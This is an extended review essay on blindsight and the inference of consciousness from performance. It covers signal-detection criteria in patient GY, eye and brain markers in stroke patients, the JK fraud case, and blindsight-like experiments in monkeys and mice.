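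Michel and Lau think that GY knew in general how well he did in the blind field but couldn't tell which answers were right. They add that if his experience were merely strange, he should have learned to use it. People can learn to use very unfamiliar experiences, such as those produced by devices that turn images into sounds or touch, but GY still had trouble after years of experiments. This counts less against Phillips if GY practiced without feedback after each answer, because such practice would teach him little about which experiences to trust.

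The result is also weaker than some later descriptions suggest. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, write that GY had "no idea" whether his responses were correct. The 2011 study found only that he was better at telling whether he was correct in his intact field than in his blind field. A noisier link between answers and bets in the blind field would produce that difference, and Freeman and colleagues mention Azzopardi and Cowey's earlier suggestion that GY's criteria for confidence were unstable. Poor insight is evidence that his blind-field vision was abnormal, but it is evidence that he experienced nothing only if we assume that people can always judge their own experiences well.

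The brain scans have a similar limitation. The bars in the intact field were fainter than those in the blind field, and GY was no more accurate with them, but they produced more activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex. Persaud, Davidson and colleagues could therefore rule out signal strength and accuracy as explanations, and suggested that the activity might reflect better insight. But the article in Discover points out that most visual information reaches the cortex through V1, so the side without V1 should produce less cortical activity whatever GY experienced.

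### Response criterion and perceptual criterion

If one fixed criterion can explain GY's reports, the dispute is about whether it governs what GY says, as Phillips thinks, or what GY experiences. Michel and Lau defend a perceptual criterion, which governs experience.

Michel and Lau argue that everyone needs something like a perceptual criterion. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't have a faint experience of an elephant each time. Some activity in the visual system must therefore be too weak to be felt. They admit that this is controversial. People may feel a slight familiarity even when they correctly say that they have never met someone, and weak visual signals may be faintly felt in the same way.

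The two kinds of criterion produce the same answers, and therefore the same hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c. If GY says "aware" to 3 percent of the bars, he may be reporting every experience he has, or he may experience every bar and report only the strongest experiences.

Outside evidence can sometimes show whether a change in criterion reflects a change in perception or in response strategy. When a single flash comes with two beeps, people often see two flashes. In an experiment this can show up as a change in criterion, a greater readiness to answer "two", even though the beeps have changed what people see. Michel and Lau also cite experiments in which researchers used light to raise or lower the activity of V1 neurons in mice. The mice became more or less willing to report a stimulus, with little change in sensitivity. The researchers varied the activity unpredictably from trial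 to trial, which was probably too fast for the mice to have adjusted a deliberate strategy.

This evidence answers a challenge from Phillips, who had granted that his view would lose its advantage in simplicity if there were independent evidence for a perceptual criterion. The illusions provide such evidence for healthy people, but they do not show that a perceptual criterion can be so high that a person feels nothing and still chooses correctly three times out of four.

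One of Michel and Lau's own tests gives an awkward result when applied to GY. They cite studies in which perceptual biases typically changed people's confidence, while response biases, such as those caused by rewarding one answer, did not always do so. GY reported awareness far less often in the blind field but bet high just as often, which looks more like a response bias. Michel and Lau can reply that he based his bets on general knowledge of how well he did, not on confidence in each answer, in which case the bets cannot show which kind of bias he had.

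Michel and Lau end by asking sceptics whether awareness could ever differ between two conditions with equal sensitivity if every difference in criterion is by definition a difference in responding. If it could not, no experiment could reveal blindsight. Michel and Lau's own account must also be testable. If they can place the perceptual criterion wherever a patient starts saying "yes", they can treat any denial of awareness as true, so they need a way to locate the criterion that does not depend on the denial.

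### Why only static targets?

Both sides accept that an unstable criterion may explain GY's poor yes/no results with static targets. Phillips speculates that GY had everyday practice with motion in his blind field but not with static things. Michel and Lau find this plausible, but they know of no evidence that patients use the blind field in daily life, or that they use motion there more than static detail.

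In their own explanation, people normally say "yes" when they see something, which keeps the response criterion close to the perceptual one. When an experimenter encourages a patient to say "yes" more readily, the patient has to answer about signals too weak to experience. Without experience as a guide, the patient's response criterion varies. GY was sometimes aware of moving targets, which would have kept the criterion stable.

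This explains the difference between static and moving targets more directly than Phillips does, but it is hard to reconcile with the criterion that Azzopardi and Cowey measured. GY was already very reluctant to say "yes", so his response criterion should have been close to the perceptual one and fairly steady. Michel and Lau should expect trouble mainly when he said "yes" more readily. An experimenter could test this by asking GY to be strict in some sessions and lax in others, and comparing how much each criterion drifted. If it drifted just as much in the strict sessions, the explanation would be much less convincing.

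Michel and Lau also argue, against Phillips, that if the instability is only a nuisance, GY's real ability to detect static targets would be as good in the blind field as in the intact one whenever his forced-choice scores were equal. They ask why GY would then deny seeing targets he could detect so well, and in what way his experience of them was less visual. Phillips appeals to the lack of objects, shapes and colours, which may explain why GY would not say "see". It is a less convincing explanation of why he would not say "aware", which researchers chose because it implies so much less.

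### Relative blindsight in healthy people

If performance and awareness can be separated in this way, researchers should be able to produce a milder separation in people without brain damage. Lau and Passingham reported one in 2006, in the masking experiment where people identified a shape equally well at two delays but said they saw it less often at one of them. Only the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the brain, showed activity that followed the difference in reports. This finding was important for theories that tie consciousness to the prefrontal cortex.

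In 2015 Balsdon and Azzopardi claimed that response bias had led to the result. Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, replied that too much concern about criterion effects can mislead researchers. They acknowledged that people may say "not seen" by comparison with the other stimuli in an experiment. The same could apply to GY in 2011, since he could compare the bars in his blind field with bars he saw normally.

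Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, argue that someone may judge the shape from one part of an experience and rate its visibility from another. The delay before the mask doesn't matter for telling a square from a diamond, but it can still affect how clearly the whole display seems to appear. Equal accuracy with different ratings would then reflect partly different experiences rather than unconscious perception of the shape. This develops Phillips's point about matched performance and fits the masking experiment well. Kim and Chong do not deny that blindsight is possible, but think researchers have overestimated how far performance and consciousness dissociate.

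The effects in healthy people are also small, at a few percentage points of reported visibility according to Freeman and colleagues, compared with the 40 points between GY's two fields. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* describes early attempts to induce something like blindsight in healthy people as controversial and hard to replicate. In Peters and Lau's two-interval betting task, people could bet better than chance as soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, as Phillips (2021) stresses in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel calls results from such bias-controlled experiments bad news for enthusiasts of unconscious perception. The argument from matched performance therefore still depends mostly on patients,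 and largely on GY.

### Inducing blindsight with ultrasound

Freeman and colleagues want to reduce that dependence by producing blindsight-like behaviour in healthy volunteers. Their method, transcranial focused ultrasound, sends pressure waves through the skull and concentrates them on a small region of the brain, where they alter neural activity. At 500 kilohertz, the wavelength in tissue is about 3 millimetres, which sets a rough limit on how small the region can be. Magnetic stimulation is less precise and cannot easily reach deep structures.

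They propose to suppress parts of the prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, because one side can often compensate for the other. The volunteers would do the yes/no and two-interval tasks that Azzopardi and Cowey gave GY, once with real stimulation and once with sham stimulation, and rate their confidence after each trial. If prefrontal cortex helps to make vision conscious, suppressing it should lower yes/no sensitivity more than two-interval sensitivity, raising the ratio of two-interval to yes/no sensitivity above √2. Confidence should also fall and predict accuracy less well.

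Rounis and colleagues provided some precedent in 2010, when they applied magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex of people judging the positions of a square and a diamond. Visibility ratings fell and became less closely related to accuracy, while accuracy stayed matched. Freeman and colleagues note that others have questioned whether the result replicates. They also do not yet know how to make the effect of ultrasound last through the hundreds or thousands of trials these tasks require, and studies conflict on which settings excite neurons and which suppress them.

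Success would give researchers many subjects with intact visual cortex, but it would not by itself decide between Phillips and his critics. Suppressing the prefrontal cortex might make people's criteria unstable, which would raise the ratio above √2 without removing any experience. The suppression might also make people less confident about what they still saw. But unlike GY, who lost his normal vision on the right at the age of eight, healthy volunteers could look at the same stimulus with and without stimulation, minutes apart, and say whether it had faded, changed or disappeared.

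## Checking patients' reports against eye and brain measures, 2022–2026

A volunteer's report that a stimulus has faded still depends on their criterion, so some researchers have looked for involuntary signs of awareness. In people with normal sight, changes in pupil size, blinking and microsaccades (tiny eye movements made while looking at one point) can predict whether they noticed a faint stimulus. If the same changes followed a stimulus that a patient denied seeing, that would be some reason to doubt the denial.

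Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight patients and eight people with normal sight of similar age and education. Seven of the patients had suffered strokes and one a head injury, between 9 and 39 months earlier. The patients looked at a central cross while an image appeared for three seconds in either the blind or the intact field. One image in five was a target, a red plus sign or x. Patients who saw or sensed a target, however faintly, pressed one of two keys to say which it was. The other images required no response. After each block of 40 trials, the patients said whether they had seen or sensed anything on either side.

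All eight patients reported some experience in the blind field. Kronemer and colleagues classed four as aware because these patients reported experiences for more than 10 percent of the images shown there. The other four each reported experiences on only about 6 to 12 occasions, some of which may have been false alarms. One patient, P1, wondered whether his mind was "playing tricks".

| Patient | Responded to targets in blind field | Eyes responded | Often reported experience | In the patient's words |
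|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | yes | yes | yes | "incomplete like a bad signal" |
| P4 | only in a later task | yes | yes | "feeling of movement" |
| P7 | yes | yes | yes | "a little more washed out" |
| P8 | no | yes | yes | "felt there was a fog over the left side" |
| P1 | no | no | no | "so faint and fast" |
| P3 | no | no | no | "had the feeling to look to the right" |
| P5 | no | yes | no | "very slight shadows" |
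| P6 | no | no | no | "felt once that there was something on the right" |

The eye responses matched the reports in seven of the eight patients. Five patients had eye responses and four were classed as aware, so a match this good would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. A change in any one of the three measures counted as an eye response, which made a positive result easier to get.

Patients P2 and P7 are poor tests of whether eye measures can reveal hidden awareness, because they had weak vision in the blind field and reported it. Before the experiment, Kronemer and colleagues moved the image around each patient's blind field until the patient said they could not perceive it. They found no such place for P2 or P7, who then reported more than 90 percent of the targets in the blind field.

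Kronemer and colleagues also trained a computer program to tell from each person's eye data whether an image or a blank screen had been present. For images that required no response, it was right 69 percent of the time for people with normal sight and 67 percent for the patients' intact fields, where chance was about 50 percent. In the blind field, it did not significantly beat chance for either group of patients. But the aware group had only four patients, and with four patients the study's rank-based test cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625. That group's result would not have been significant even if the program had beaten chance for all four.

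The program did better for the aware patients than for the unaware ones (p = 0.029). This is some evidence that the eye responses were related to reported experience, but there were only four patients in each group.

### P4's feelings of movement

P4 had lost the upper right quarter of his visual field after a stroke damaged part of his left V1. In the original task he responded to every target in his intact field and none in his blind field. But his pupils, blinks and microsaccades all changed when an image appeared in the blind field, so Kronemer and colleagues interviewed him again. He told them he sometimes felt movement or vibration there, or saw something like static on an old television. He had thought these experiences came at random.

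They then gave him a version of the task with only red targets and asked him to press a key whenever he had any such sensation, whether or not he thought a target had caused it. He now responded to 54 percent of the targets in the blind field and never pressed a key more than five seconds after a target appeared. Targets came 9 to 13 seconds apart, so more than half of random key presses would have fallen outside that window.

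His reaction times also link the sensations to the targets. He took 1.33 seconds on average to respond in the blind field, but seven of the 54 responses came at around four seconds, perhaps because he had noticed the target disappear. Without those seven, the average would be about 0.9 seconds, the same as in his intact field.

P4 had noticed the sensations earlier but did not know that they had anything to do with the screen. His silence therefore doesn't fit the usual explanation, that a patient sees something faintly but is too cautious to say so. A graded scale might also have missed the sensations, since he could truthfully have reported no experience *of the stimulus*. The instruction that helped was to report any sensation at all.

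When P4 felt something, he chose the right orientation 34 times out of 54, or 63 percent (p = 0.038). He called these answers "instinct" and "inspired guess". A feeling of vibration would not reveal whether the target was a plus sign or an x, so his experience might not explain his accuracy. This evidence is weak because a few more wrong answers would have brought him down to chance. Kronemer and colleagues did not ask him to guess about the targets he didn't feel, which would have been a more direct test of unconscious vision.

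In *On the bright side of blindsight*, de Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna (2024) describe unexpected awareness outside formal tests in TN, the patient who had walked down a cluttered corridor. He could detect coloured objects, especially red ones, slowly and with effort, but he reported full awareness of the colour. According to the BPS Research Digest, de Gelder and her colleagues think standard, highly structured tests may be a poor way to find such abilities and want researchers to re-examine other patients.

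### Expecting to see nothing

Derrien, Garric, Sergent and Chokron had already suggested in *The nature of blindsight* (2022) why a patient might disregard sensations like P4's. Patients often think of the blind field as something like the back of their head, where they can't see anything, so the brain may treat activity caused by a real stimulus as noise. An experimenter who keeps asking about sensations in the blind field may weaken the patient's expectation of seeing nothing there.

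Derrien and her colleagues predict that patients who have never heard of blindsight will perform better if someone first tells them they may have hidden visual abilities. P4's results fit the general idea but don't test this prediction, because his new instructions changed what he was supposed to report. It is also unclear whether the expectation raises the perceptual criterion or only the response criterion, and an improvement after the briefing would not show which.

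One proposal reconciles the unconscious and degraded-vision accounts by placing patients on a spectrum with three dimensions: how well they discriminate stimuli, how much they feel, and how closely the experience resembles seeing. A patient could score high on one dimension and low on another. Under this proposal, discrimination may depend on routes that bypass V1 to reach other visual areas, and a feeling that something is there may also require connections to the prefrontal cortex.

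The three dimensions are useful for describing differences between patients, and they allow one patient's position to change with the task. They don't settle the main dispute, because Phillips could accept all three and still deny that anyone deliberately discriminates stimuli without any experience of them. Testing this requires measuring experience, and Derrien and her colleagues concede that for this "we can only rely on reports". They recommend the Sensation Awareness Scale over the PAS for these patients.

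### P5 and the missing guesses

P5, a 72-year-old stroke patient, rarely reported anything in her blind field. But when an image appeared there, her blinks and microsaccades decreased about as much as for images in her intact field. Kronemer and colleagues suggest her brain may have processed the images unconsciously, but they can't rule out that she was aware of them.

Before his second interview, P4 was much like P5, with eye responses in the blind field but no responses to the targets. His eye responses led the researchers to give him a new task, which revealed awareness. They adapted the task only for him, so nobody knows whether P5 would also have reported sensations under the new instructions. Her eye responses would have been a good clue to hidden awareness if she had, but otherwise she would be a stronger candidate for unconscious processing, though still not for blindsight.

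The original task could not test for blindsight, because people pressed a key only when they perceived a target and never had to guess about targets they did not perceive. A patient with type 1 blindsight could have pressed no key for any target in the blind field, and so been indistinguishable from someone with no residual vision.

The brains of the three unaware patients without eye responses may also have processed very little of the images, consciously or unconsciously. The comparison between the aware and unaware groups may therefore show only that eye responses accompany residual vision.

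P8's case was simpler. He responded to only 6 percent of the targets in his blind field and so seemed nearly blind there, but he told the researchers that he saw most of the images. Red looked greyish to him, so he couldn't pick out the targets and had decided not to respond. His pupil response was consistent with this account, but he had already explained his low response rate himself.

### Can the pupil show how bright something looks?

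Pupil size might also reveal something about what a patient's experience is like. Kronemer and colleagues used the glare illusion, in which a white square seems to glow because the squares around it fade from black to white towards the centre. In a "nonglare" version, the surrounding squares are turned around, so the image gives off the same amount of light but its centre doesn't glow. Earlier studies found that people's pupils shrink more for the glare version, as if it were brighter.

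If a patient's pupil followed this illusion in the blind field, that would suggest the patient's visual system had registered both the figure's presence and how bright it appears to normal vision. Kronemer and colleagues expected the aware patients' pupils to follow both real and illusory brightness, and the unaware patients' pupils to follow only real brightness.

Neither prediction held. The aware patients' pupils shrank in response to images in the blind field, but not significantly more for an all-white figure than for the glare or nonglare figures. As a group, the unaware patients showed no pupil response, even to the white figure. Kronemer and colleagues link the first result to the aware patients' reports of vague experiences with little visual detail. But damage to the pathways that control the pupil could produce the same result whatever the patients experienced. Kronemer and colleagues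 cite an older study in which some people with cortical blindness showed a pupil response only to very bright light, such as direct sunlight, and only after time in the dark.

The statistics can't support much of a conclusion about the blind field either, because Kronemer and colleagues again used a test that could not give a significant result with four patients, even if all four had responded more strongly to brighter figures.

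There is a further problem with how they tested the illusion. For each person, they fitted a straight line through the pupil sizes for the white, glare and nonglare figures, in that order, and tested whether it sloped. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three pupil sizes and the figures are evenly spaced along the line, then

slope = (y₃ − y₁)/2.

The slope does not depend on y₂, the value for the glare figure. The significant slopes in the intact field therefore show that pupils shrank more for the white figure, which really was brighter, than for the nonglare one, but they don't show an effect of the illusion. The patients also did not judge the glare figure significantly brighter than the nonglare one when they looked at both directly, although people with normal sight did.

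### Why a marker needs reports

Eye responses are supposed to correct errors in people's reports, but a response that matched those reports perfectly would reproduce the errors. To find out whether a bodily response goes with awareness, researchers compare trials on which people say they noticed a stimulus with trials on which they say they did not. If people have faint experiences they don't report, the researchers will count some conscious trials as unconscious.

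Suppose a person's pupil response simply grows with the strength of the internal signal. The signal has a d′ of 1.5, and the person reports a stimulus when the signal exceeds 1.5, so they report half of the stimuli. The signal averages about 2.3 on reported trials, 0.7 on unreported trials and 0 when the screen is blank. The pupil response therefore predicts the person's reports, and it also occurs weakly for stimuli they deny noticing. These figures would be the same whether experience began at a signal of 0.5 or 1.5.

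P5's eye responses show that the images affected her nervous system, but not whether the effect was strong enough for her to feel. Kronemer and colleagues write that earlier studies found that pupil responses could predict both conscious vision and blindsight, and that some people with blindsight had no pupil response. They recommend using eye measures alongside reports, behaviour and brain recordings.

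Researchers could at least check whether a marker depends on people's willingness to report seeing something by paying healthy volunteers to say "yes" more readily in some sessions than in others. A marker that shifted with the payments would be of little use for checking a patient's denial. A stable marker would be more helpful, but researchers would still have to decide how strong it must be to count as a sign of experience.

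The same difficulty applies to direct measures of the brain. Kiefer and Kammer describe studies in which the frequency of the brain's alpha rhythm was related to how well people performed, while the rhythm's strength was related to how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The frequency may therefore track ability and the strength may track people's judgement of their own answers, but neither necessarily measures experience.

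### Brain recordings from P4 and SL

Kronemer and colleagues also recorded P4's brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. They placed the intact-field images in the lower right of his visual field, so that his left visual cortex would process images from both the blind and intact fields. Images in the blind field produced smaller responses than those in the intact field, but with similar timing. The responses in both fields rose at about 100 milliseconds, dipped between 100 and 225 milliseconds, and later shifted in the negative direction.

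The recording confirms that signals from the blind field reached P4's cortex. It cannot show which signals he felt, because Kronemer and colleagues averaged all the trials. The smaller response might mean that his damaged visual system responded weakly on every trial, or that it responded fairly normally on some trials and only slightly on others. They recommend comparing blind-field stimuli that a patient notices with ones that the same patient misses.

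Mazzi and colleagues had done something close to this in their recordings from AM, LF and SL. Each patient saw the same two discs throughout, so changes in the display could not explain why the early dip in voltage grew with the PAS ratings. But accuracy was at chance at the two lowest levels, so the correct answers they analysed there were mostly lucky guesses, and the recordings couldn't show what happens when someone discriminates a stimulus without awareness. Some averages also came from few trials, including 27 at level 0 for AM.

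In an earlier study, *Lights from the Dark* (2017), SL judged the orientation of moving stripes in her blind field better than chance. She reported no visual experience of their features, only a sensation that something had appeared. She described the same sensation for static stripes, so it could not easily explain why motion improved her discrimination. This reverses the matched-performance argument, because her reported experience stayed the same while her performance changed.

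The brain recordings supported the same conclusion. An early wave and a later one at the front of the head accompanied SL's sensation, while a late wave over the back of her intact right hemisphere seemed to accompany her correct answers. This is better evidence for discrimination without a matching experience than anything in P4's results. But SL's description was coarse, and sensations she described the same way may still have differed. A graded rating after every trial might have revealed a difference.

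SL also had no identifiable P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Some researchers treat the P300 as a sign of conscious perception because they think a stimulus becomes conscious when its signal spreads widely through the brain. By that standard, SL's sensation would not count as conscious, even though she reported it. The brain wave a researcher trusts as a sign of consciousness thus depends partly on their theory of consciousness.

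### JK and a charge of fraud

Lane, Liou and colleagues (2024), in *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis*, used the P300 to check a patient's claim that he was blind. The patient, JK, went blind after a car accident in Taiwan in 2009, but repeated brain scans found no damage to V1. He could still hit a handball, and a court found him guilty of faking his blindness. A government body then asked Lane and colleagues to find a scientific way to check his account.

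Lane and colleagues showed JK six faces in random order, one of them his own. People usually produce a larger P300 when they recognise their own face, even if they say nothing about it. The researchers also used brain scans to compare his visual cortex function with that of healthy people, and concluded that the combined results supported his account.

Such tests can help show whether someone is hiding normal vision. They are much less useful for faint experiences like those JK described. On the Sensation Awareness Scale, he placed himself between being unsure that he had seen anything and feeling something. A person could have experiences that weak without recognising a face.

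JK's own account challenges the idea that experience guides successful action. He sometimes saw a yellow patch when a ball came towards him, but it still seemed to hover about a foot away after the ball had hit him in the forehead. He played better when he ignored the patch. If he is right about this delay, the patch came too late to guide his hand.

But he may have relied on other cues. The person throwing usually called out first, and even after three months of practice he caught only about one Frisbee in ten. JK also has no known damage to V1, so his case falls outside Weiskrantz's definition of blindsight. Lane and colleagues suspect he has damage that their scans could not detect.

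## Inferring consciousness from performance without report in animals and machines

JK could describe his yellow patch and say that it came too late. A monkey cannot do this, and a computer program that did might only be repeating the way people talk. Researchers who want to know whether an animal or a machine is conscious usually infer either that there was no experience because there was no report, or that there was one because performance was good.

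For decades, blindsight was the standard reason to distrust inferring consciousness from good performance, because GY and other patients chose correctly while denying any experience. The graded-scale studies cast doubt on whether those denials show that patients experienced nothing, since a patient who says "no" may still have a faint experience. Blindsight is therefore a much less certain counterexample to inferring consciousness from performance.

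Even if nobody ever finds a person who can identify a stimulus without experiencing it, that would not prove that performance always indicates consciousness. It would make performance a good sign of consciousness in people, who are already conscious of a great deal. GY was awake, saw the left half of the room normally and heard the experimenter's questions, so the only doubt was whether one more piece of information in his brain was also conscious. The doubt about a motion sensor is whether it has any experience at all.

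The value of a good score depends on how likely it would be without experience:

odds of experience after the test = odds before × P(score if experience) / P(score if no experience).

Suppose a person names the orientation of 20 lines correctly, and the only alternative to experiencing them is to guess. Guessing would produce that score about once in a million attempts, so the score greatly raises the odds that the person experienced the lines. A camera with software that measures orientation would also get all 20 right whether or not it had experiences, so its score would not change the odds that it has them. Phillips argues that blindsight is not a case of people discriminating deliberately without experience. If he is right, there is one less reason to think that people could get such a score without experience, but the camera's score would still not be evidence that it has experiences.

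### How often function and experience come apart in people

Kim and Chong make the fullest recent case for trusting performance as a sign of consciousness in people. They point out that nobody can measure experience directly. Researchers measure accuracy or verbal report instead because these seem obviously linked to experience. If blindsight and similar cases show that this intuition is badly wrong, they argue, the science of consciousness has little foundation.

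They think most of these cases come from crude measures. A person may be aware of an object's colour but not its form, or its coarse outline but not its details. Someone who is asked only "did you see the face?" may say no and then guess something about it correctly. Kim and Chong apply the same idea to inattentional blindness, in which people doing a demanding task miss something obvious, such as a person in a gorilla suit. In one experiment they cite, people who denied noticing an unexpected object could still tell where it had been and what colour and shape it was. Either partial awareness or unconscious perception could produce these scores.

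Kim and Chong also offer a reason why function and experience should go together. They treat consciousness as the brain's ongoing assessment of which of its internal representations are reliable enough to use. People then decide what to attempt based on what they are conscious of. For example, a person who sees a cup clearly will reach for it, while one who sees only a blur will hesitate.

They suggest checking whether a task is a good measure of consciousness by changing one feature of a stimulus so that people do better at the task. The task is a reasonable measure of whether people are conscious of that feature if their confidence rises along with their accuracy, but not if only their accuracy rises. GY's bets followed his accuracy less closely in his blind field than in his intact field, so by this standard his scores in the blind field would be a poorer guide to his experience.

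None of this carries over directly to other species or to software. Kim and Chong confine their argument to people's intuitions about their own experience, and say that it cannot test claims about experience that makes no difference to function. They also note that people automatically attribute minds to animals, chatbots and even objects. They assume that chatbots are not conscious, and if they are right, the intuition is wrong in that case. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which people who used a language model more were also more inclined to attribute experiences to it. Frequent users may know the technology better, but habit could equally explain this inclination.

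### Monkeys that classed a light as a blank

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found a way to get something like a report from macaques that had lost V1 on one side. Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, describes their two tasks. In the first, the monkey touched a square in the middle of a screen, a light flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching the place where the light had been. The monkeys were right more than 90 percent of the time, even with lights in the blind field.

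In the second task, some trials had no light, and the monkey earned its reward on those trials by touching a large white square that was always visible on its intact side. According to Weiskrantz, the monkeys learned this task with lights in the intact field before Cowey and Stoerig flashed a light in the blind field. The monkeys consistently responded to that light as if there had been none. Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys had "blindsight rather than degraded vision". Yoshida and Isa note that human patients later behaved much as the monkeys had in the same task.

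The conclusion depends on treating a touch on the white square as a denial of experience, but a single signal and a high criterion could produce the same touches. Suppose a light in the intact field produces an internal response nine standard deviations above the noise. A monkey learning to tell such lights from blanks should put its criterion about halfway, at 4.5. Suppose also that the same light has a d′ of only 2.5 in the blind field. The monkey can still pick the right corner out of four about 90 percent of the time, because it only has to touch the corner with the strongest internal response. But only about 2 in 100 of the internal responses to these lights exceed 4.5, so it classes nearly all the lights as blanks. It could do this without being unusually cautious, and whether or not it feels anything, because it learned its criterion from much stronger signals.

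This explanation works best for the earliest experiments, in which lights rarely appeared on the blind side and the monkeys had little chance to adjust their criterion. Cowey and Stoerig later divided the lights more evenly between the two sides. A monkey that kept losing rewards on the blind side would have had good reason to lower its criterion there. Yoshida and Isa, whose own monkeys leaned towards "yes" and still missed many lights, object that Cowey and Stoerig did not control for decision bias at all. Cowey and Stoerig also did not compare lights in the blind field with faint lights in the intact field, and they ran the two tasks months apart.

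In a related experiment, monkeys again classed targets in the blind field as blanks, but they responded more slowly to these targets than to real blanks. Comparing a signal with a criterion would explain the delay, because decisions tend to be slow near a criterion, and a signal of 2.5 is closer to a criterion of 4.5 than a signal of 0 is. But unconscious processing of the light might also have delayed the movement. The targets therefore affected the monkeys even when they classed them as blanks, but the reaction times don't establish whether the monkeys experienced them.

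Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, raise a different objection. The experiments are good evidence for blindsight only if the same kinds of stimuli are likely to become conscious in both tasks, and they may not be. In the first task the monkeys had to remember to touch whatever flashed. In the second they also had to remember what to do if nothing flashed. Kelly and Mole suggest that this extra demand narrowed the monkeys' attention, so that they overlooked lights they would have seen consciously in the first task, just as people miss things when they are concentrating hard.

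Allen-Hermanson accepts that Cowey and Stoerig's experiments do not establish blindsight by themselves, but doubts that damage to V1 would impair attention or working memory. He recommends having the monkey respond twice to the same flash, once to locate it and once to classify it. He is also puzzled that the monkeys, if they had unconscious information about the light, did not touch its position and then the white square as well. He conjectures that trying and failing to see the light consciously somehow suppresses blindsight. The criterion account requires no such suppression, since a monkey whose evidence for a light falls below its criterion will choose the square.

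Even two responses to one flash would not settle the main dispute. GY gave two responses on every trial of the four-key task, and researchers still disagree about whether he experienced nothing when he pressed the "unaware" key.

### Waiting for a cue

Researchers still identify blindsight in animals by comparing two tasks. Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026), in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, tested two monkeys three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on one side. The monkeys looked at a central point and earned a reward by moving their eyes to a white dot that appeared elsewhere. In one version, the central point stayed on and the dot appeared at an unpredictable moment. In the other, the central point vanished just as the dot appeared, so the monkey knew when to look.

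A place is usually defined as blind if the monkey fails to look there in the unpredictable version of the task, and better performance with the cue is taken as evidence of blindsight. The monkeys rarely looked correctly at dots in the blind area without the cue. With the cue, they moved their eyes towards the blind side more often, but these movements were mostly late or started in the wrong direction.

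A cue can have this effect on an ordinary weak signal. Suppose a dot has a d′ of 2 and might appear at any of ten moments. A monkey needs a criterion of about 2.6 to keep false alarms to 5 percent of trials, because noise has ten chances to exceed it. It then detects 28 of 100 dots. If a cue marks the one moment when the dot might appear, a criterion of about 1.6 gives the same false-alarm rate, and the monkey detects 64 of 100 dots of the same strength.

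The cued version also showed a dot on every trial, so Sepe and colleagues could not measure how often the monkeys would have looked towards the blind side without one. In the unpredictable version, eye movements on catch trials, which had no dot, were biased towards that area. These problems matter a great deal if someone uses the difference between the tasks to infer which dots the monkeys consciously saw, but they matter less for the study's main purpose, which was to map the eye movements that survive soon after the damage.

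### Mice that ran to the wrong target

Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, gave mice a way to opt out. The mice ran on a floating ball through a virtual scene. When a target appeared on the left or right as well as in the centre, a mouse earned water only by running to the side target. When only the central target appeared, it earned water by running to the centre. A mouse that ran to the centre when there was also a target on the right was therefore behaving as if it had not seen the right target.

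After losing V1 on the left, 14 of 16 mice usually behaved this way. Bhatla and colleagues then removed the central target, leaving only the right one. Eight of the 14 ran to the right significantly more often, even after a correction for their general tendency to run that way. Bhatla and colleagues concluded that these mice had lost conscious vision on the right and were using unconscious vision, though they call both "putative".

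A mouse with a weak signal from the right might do the same thing. A strong central target would draw its attention, but without that target, the weak signal would be its best guide. Bhatla and colleagues tested this in intact mice by making the right target fainter until the mice ran to the centre instead. When the faint target appeared alone, these mice ran to the right no more often than when the screen was blank. After the researchers restored the target's brightness and removed V1, the same mice could tell a lone target from a blank screen.

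This is good evidence that losing V1 differs from the dimming that Bhatla and colleagues tested. But the comparison did not match performance. Intact mice got no usable information from the faint target when it appeared alone, whereas mice with V1 damage got some from the target in their blind field. A closer match would be a target just bright enough for intact mice to find when it appeared alone. If they still ignored it beside the central target, a weak signal would explain the whole pattern. Bhatla and colleagues acknowledge that other levels of dimming might reproduce the effect, and say that future tests should use the same stimuli for both measures.

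This interpretation matters because Bhatla and colleagues used the task to look for brain areas that support consciousness. When they temporarily silenced the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, they saw the same behaviour and concluded that the hippocampus supports conscious vision. If running to the centre instead reflects how mice choose between a strong and a weak target, they have found that the hippocampus affects that choice, which would be interesting but would provide little evidence about experience.

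### Abilities that consciousness makes easier

In *The Search for Invertebrate Consciousness* (2022), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a test that does not require an animal to give any substitute for a report. The first step is to find abilities that conscious perception of a stimulus makes easier in people. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a subject learns that a tone predicts a puff of air that follows after a silent gap. Others are learning quickly when the rewarded and unrewarded options are swapped, and linking information from different senses.

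Researchers would then look for these abilities in an animal such as a bee. If the bee has them, they would show it stimuli under conditions that prevent conscious perception in people, such as a brief flash followed by a mask. If the whole group of abilities disappears under those conditions while simpler responses survive, Birch would count this as evidence that the bee normally perceives such stimuli consciously. A group of abilities is better evidence than any single one, which a simple mechanism might produce by itself.

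The proposal depends on knowing what people can do with a stimulus they do not experience. If researchers rely on denials to find those stimuli, they may include some that people faintly experienced. Suppose the earlier subject with a d′ of 1.5 reports a stimulus when the signal exceeds 1.5 but faintly experiences it whenever the signal exceeds 0.5. The subject then faintly experiences about 68 of every 100 stimuli they deny. If faint experience is enough for trace conditioning, the researchers will find trace conditioning on supposedly unconscious trials and wrongly drop it from the list.

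Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an ability needs consciousness when it only needs a strong signal, since reported stimuli produce stronger signals on average. They can guard against this by matching performance, but that revives the dispute over whether GY's two visual fields differed in experience or only in his criterion for reporting.

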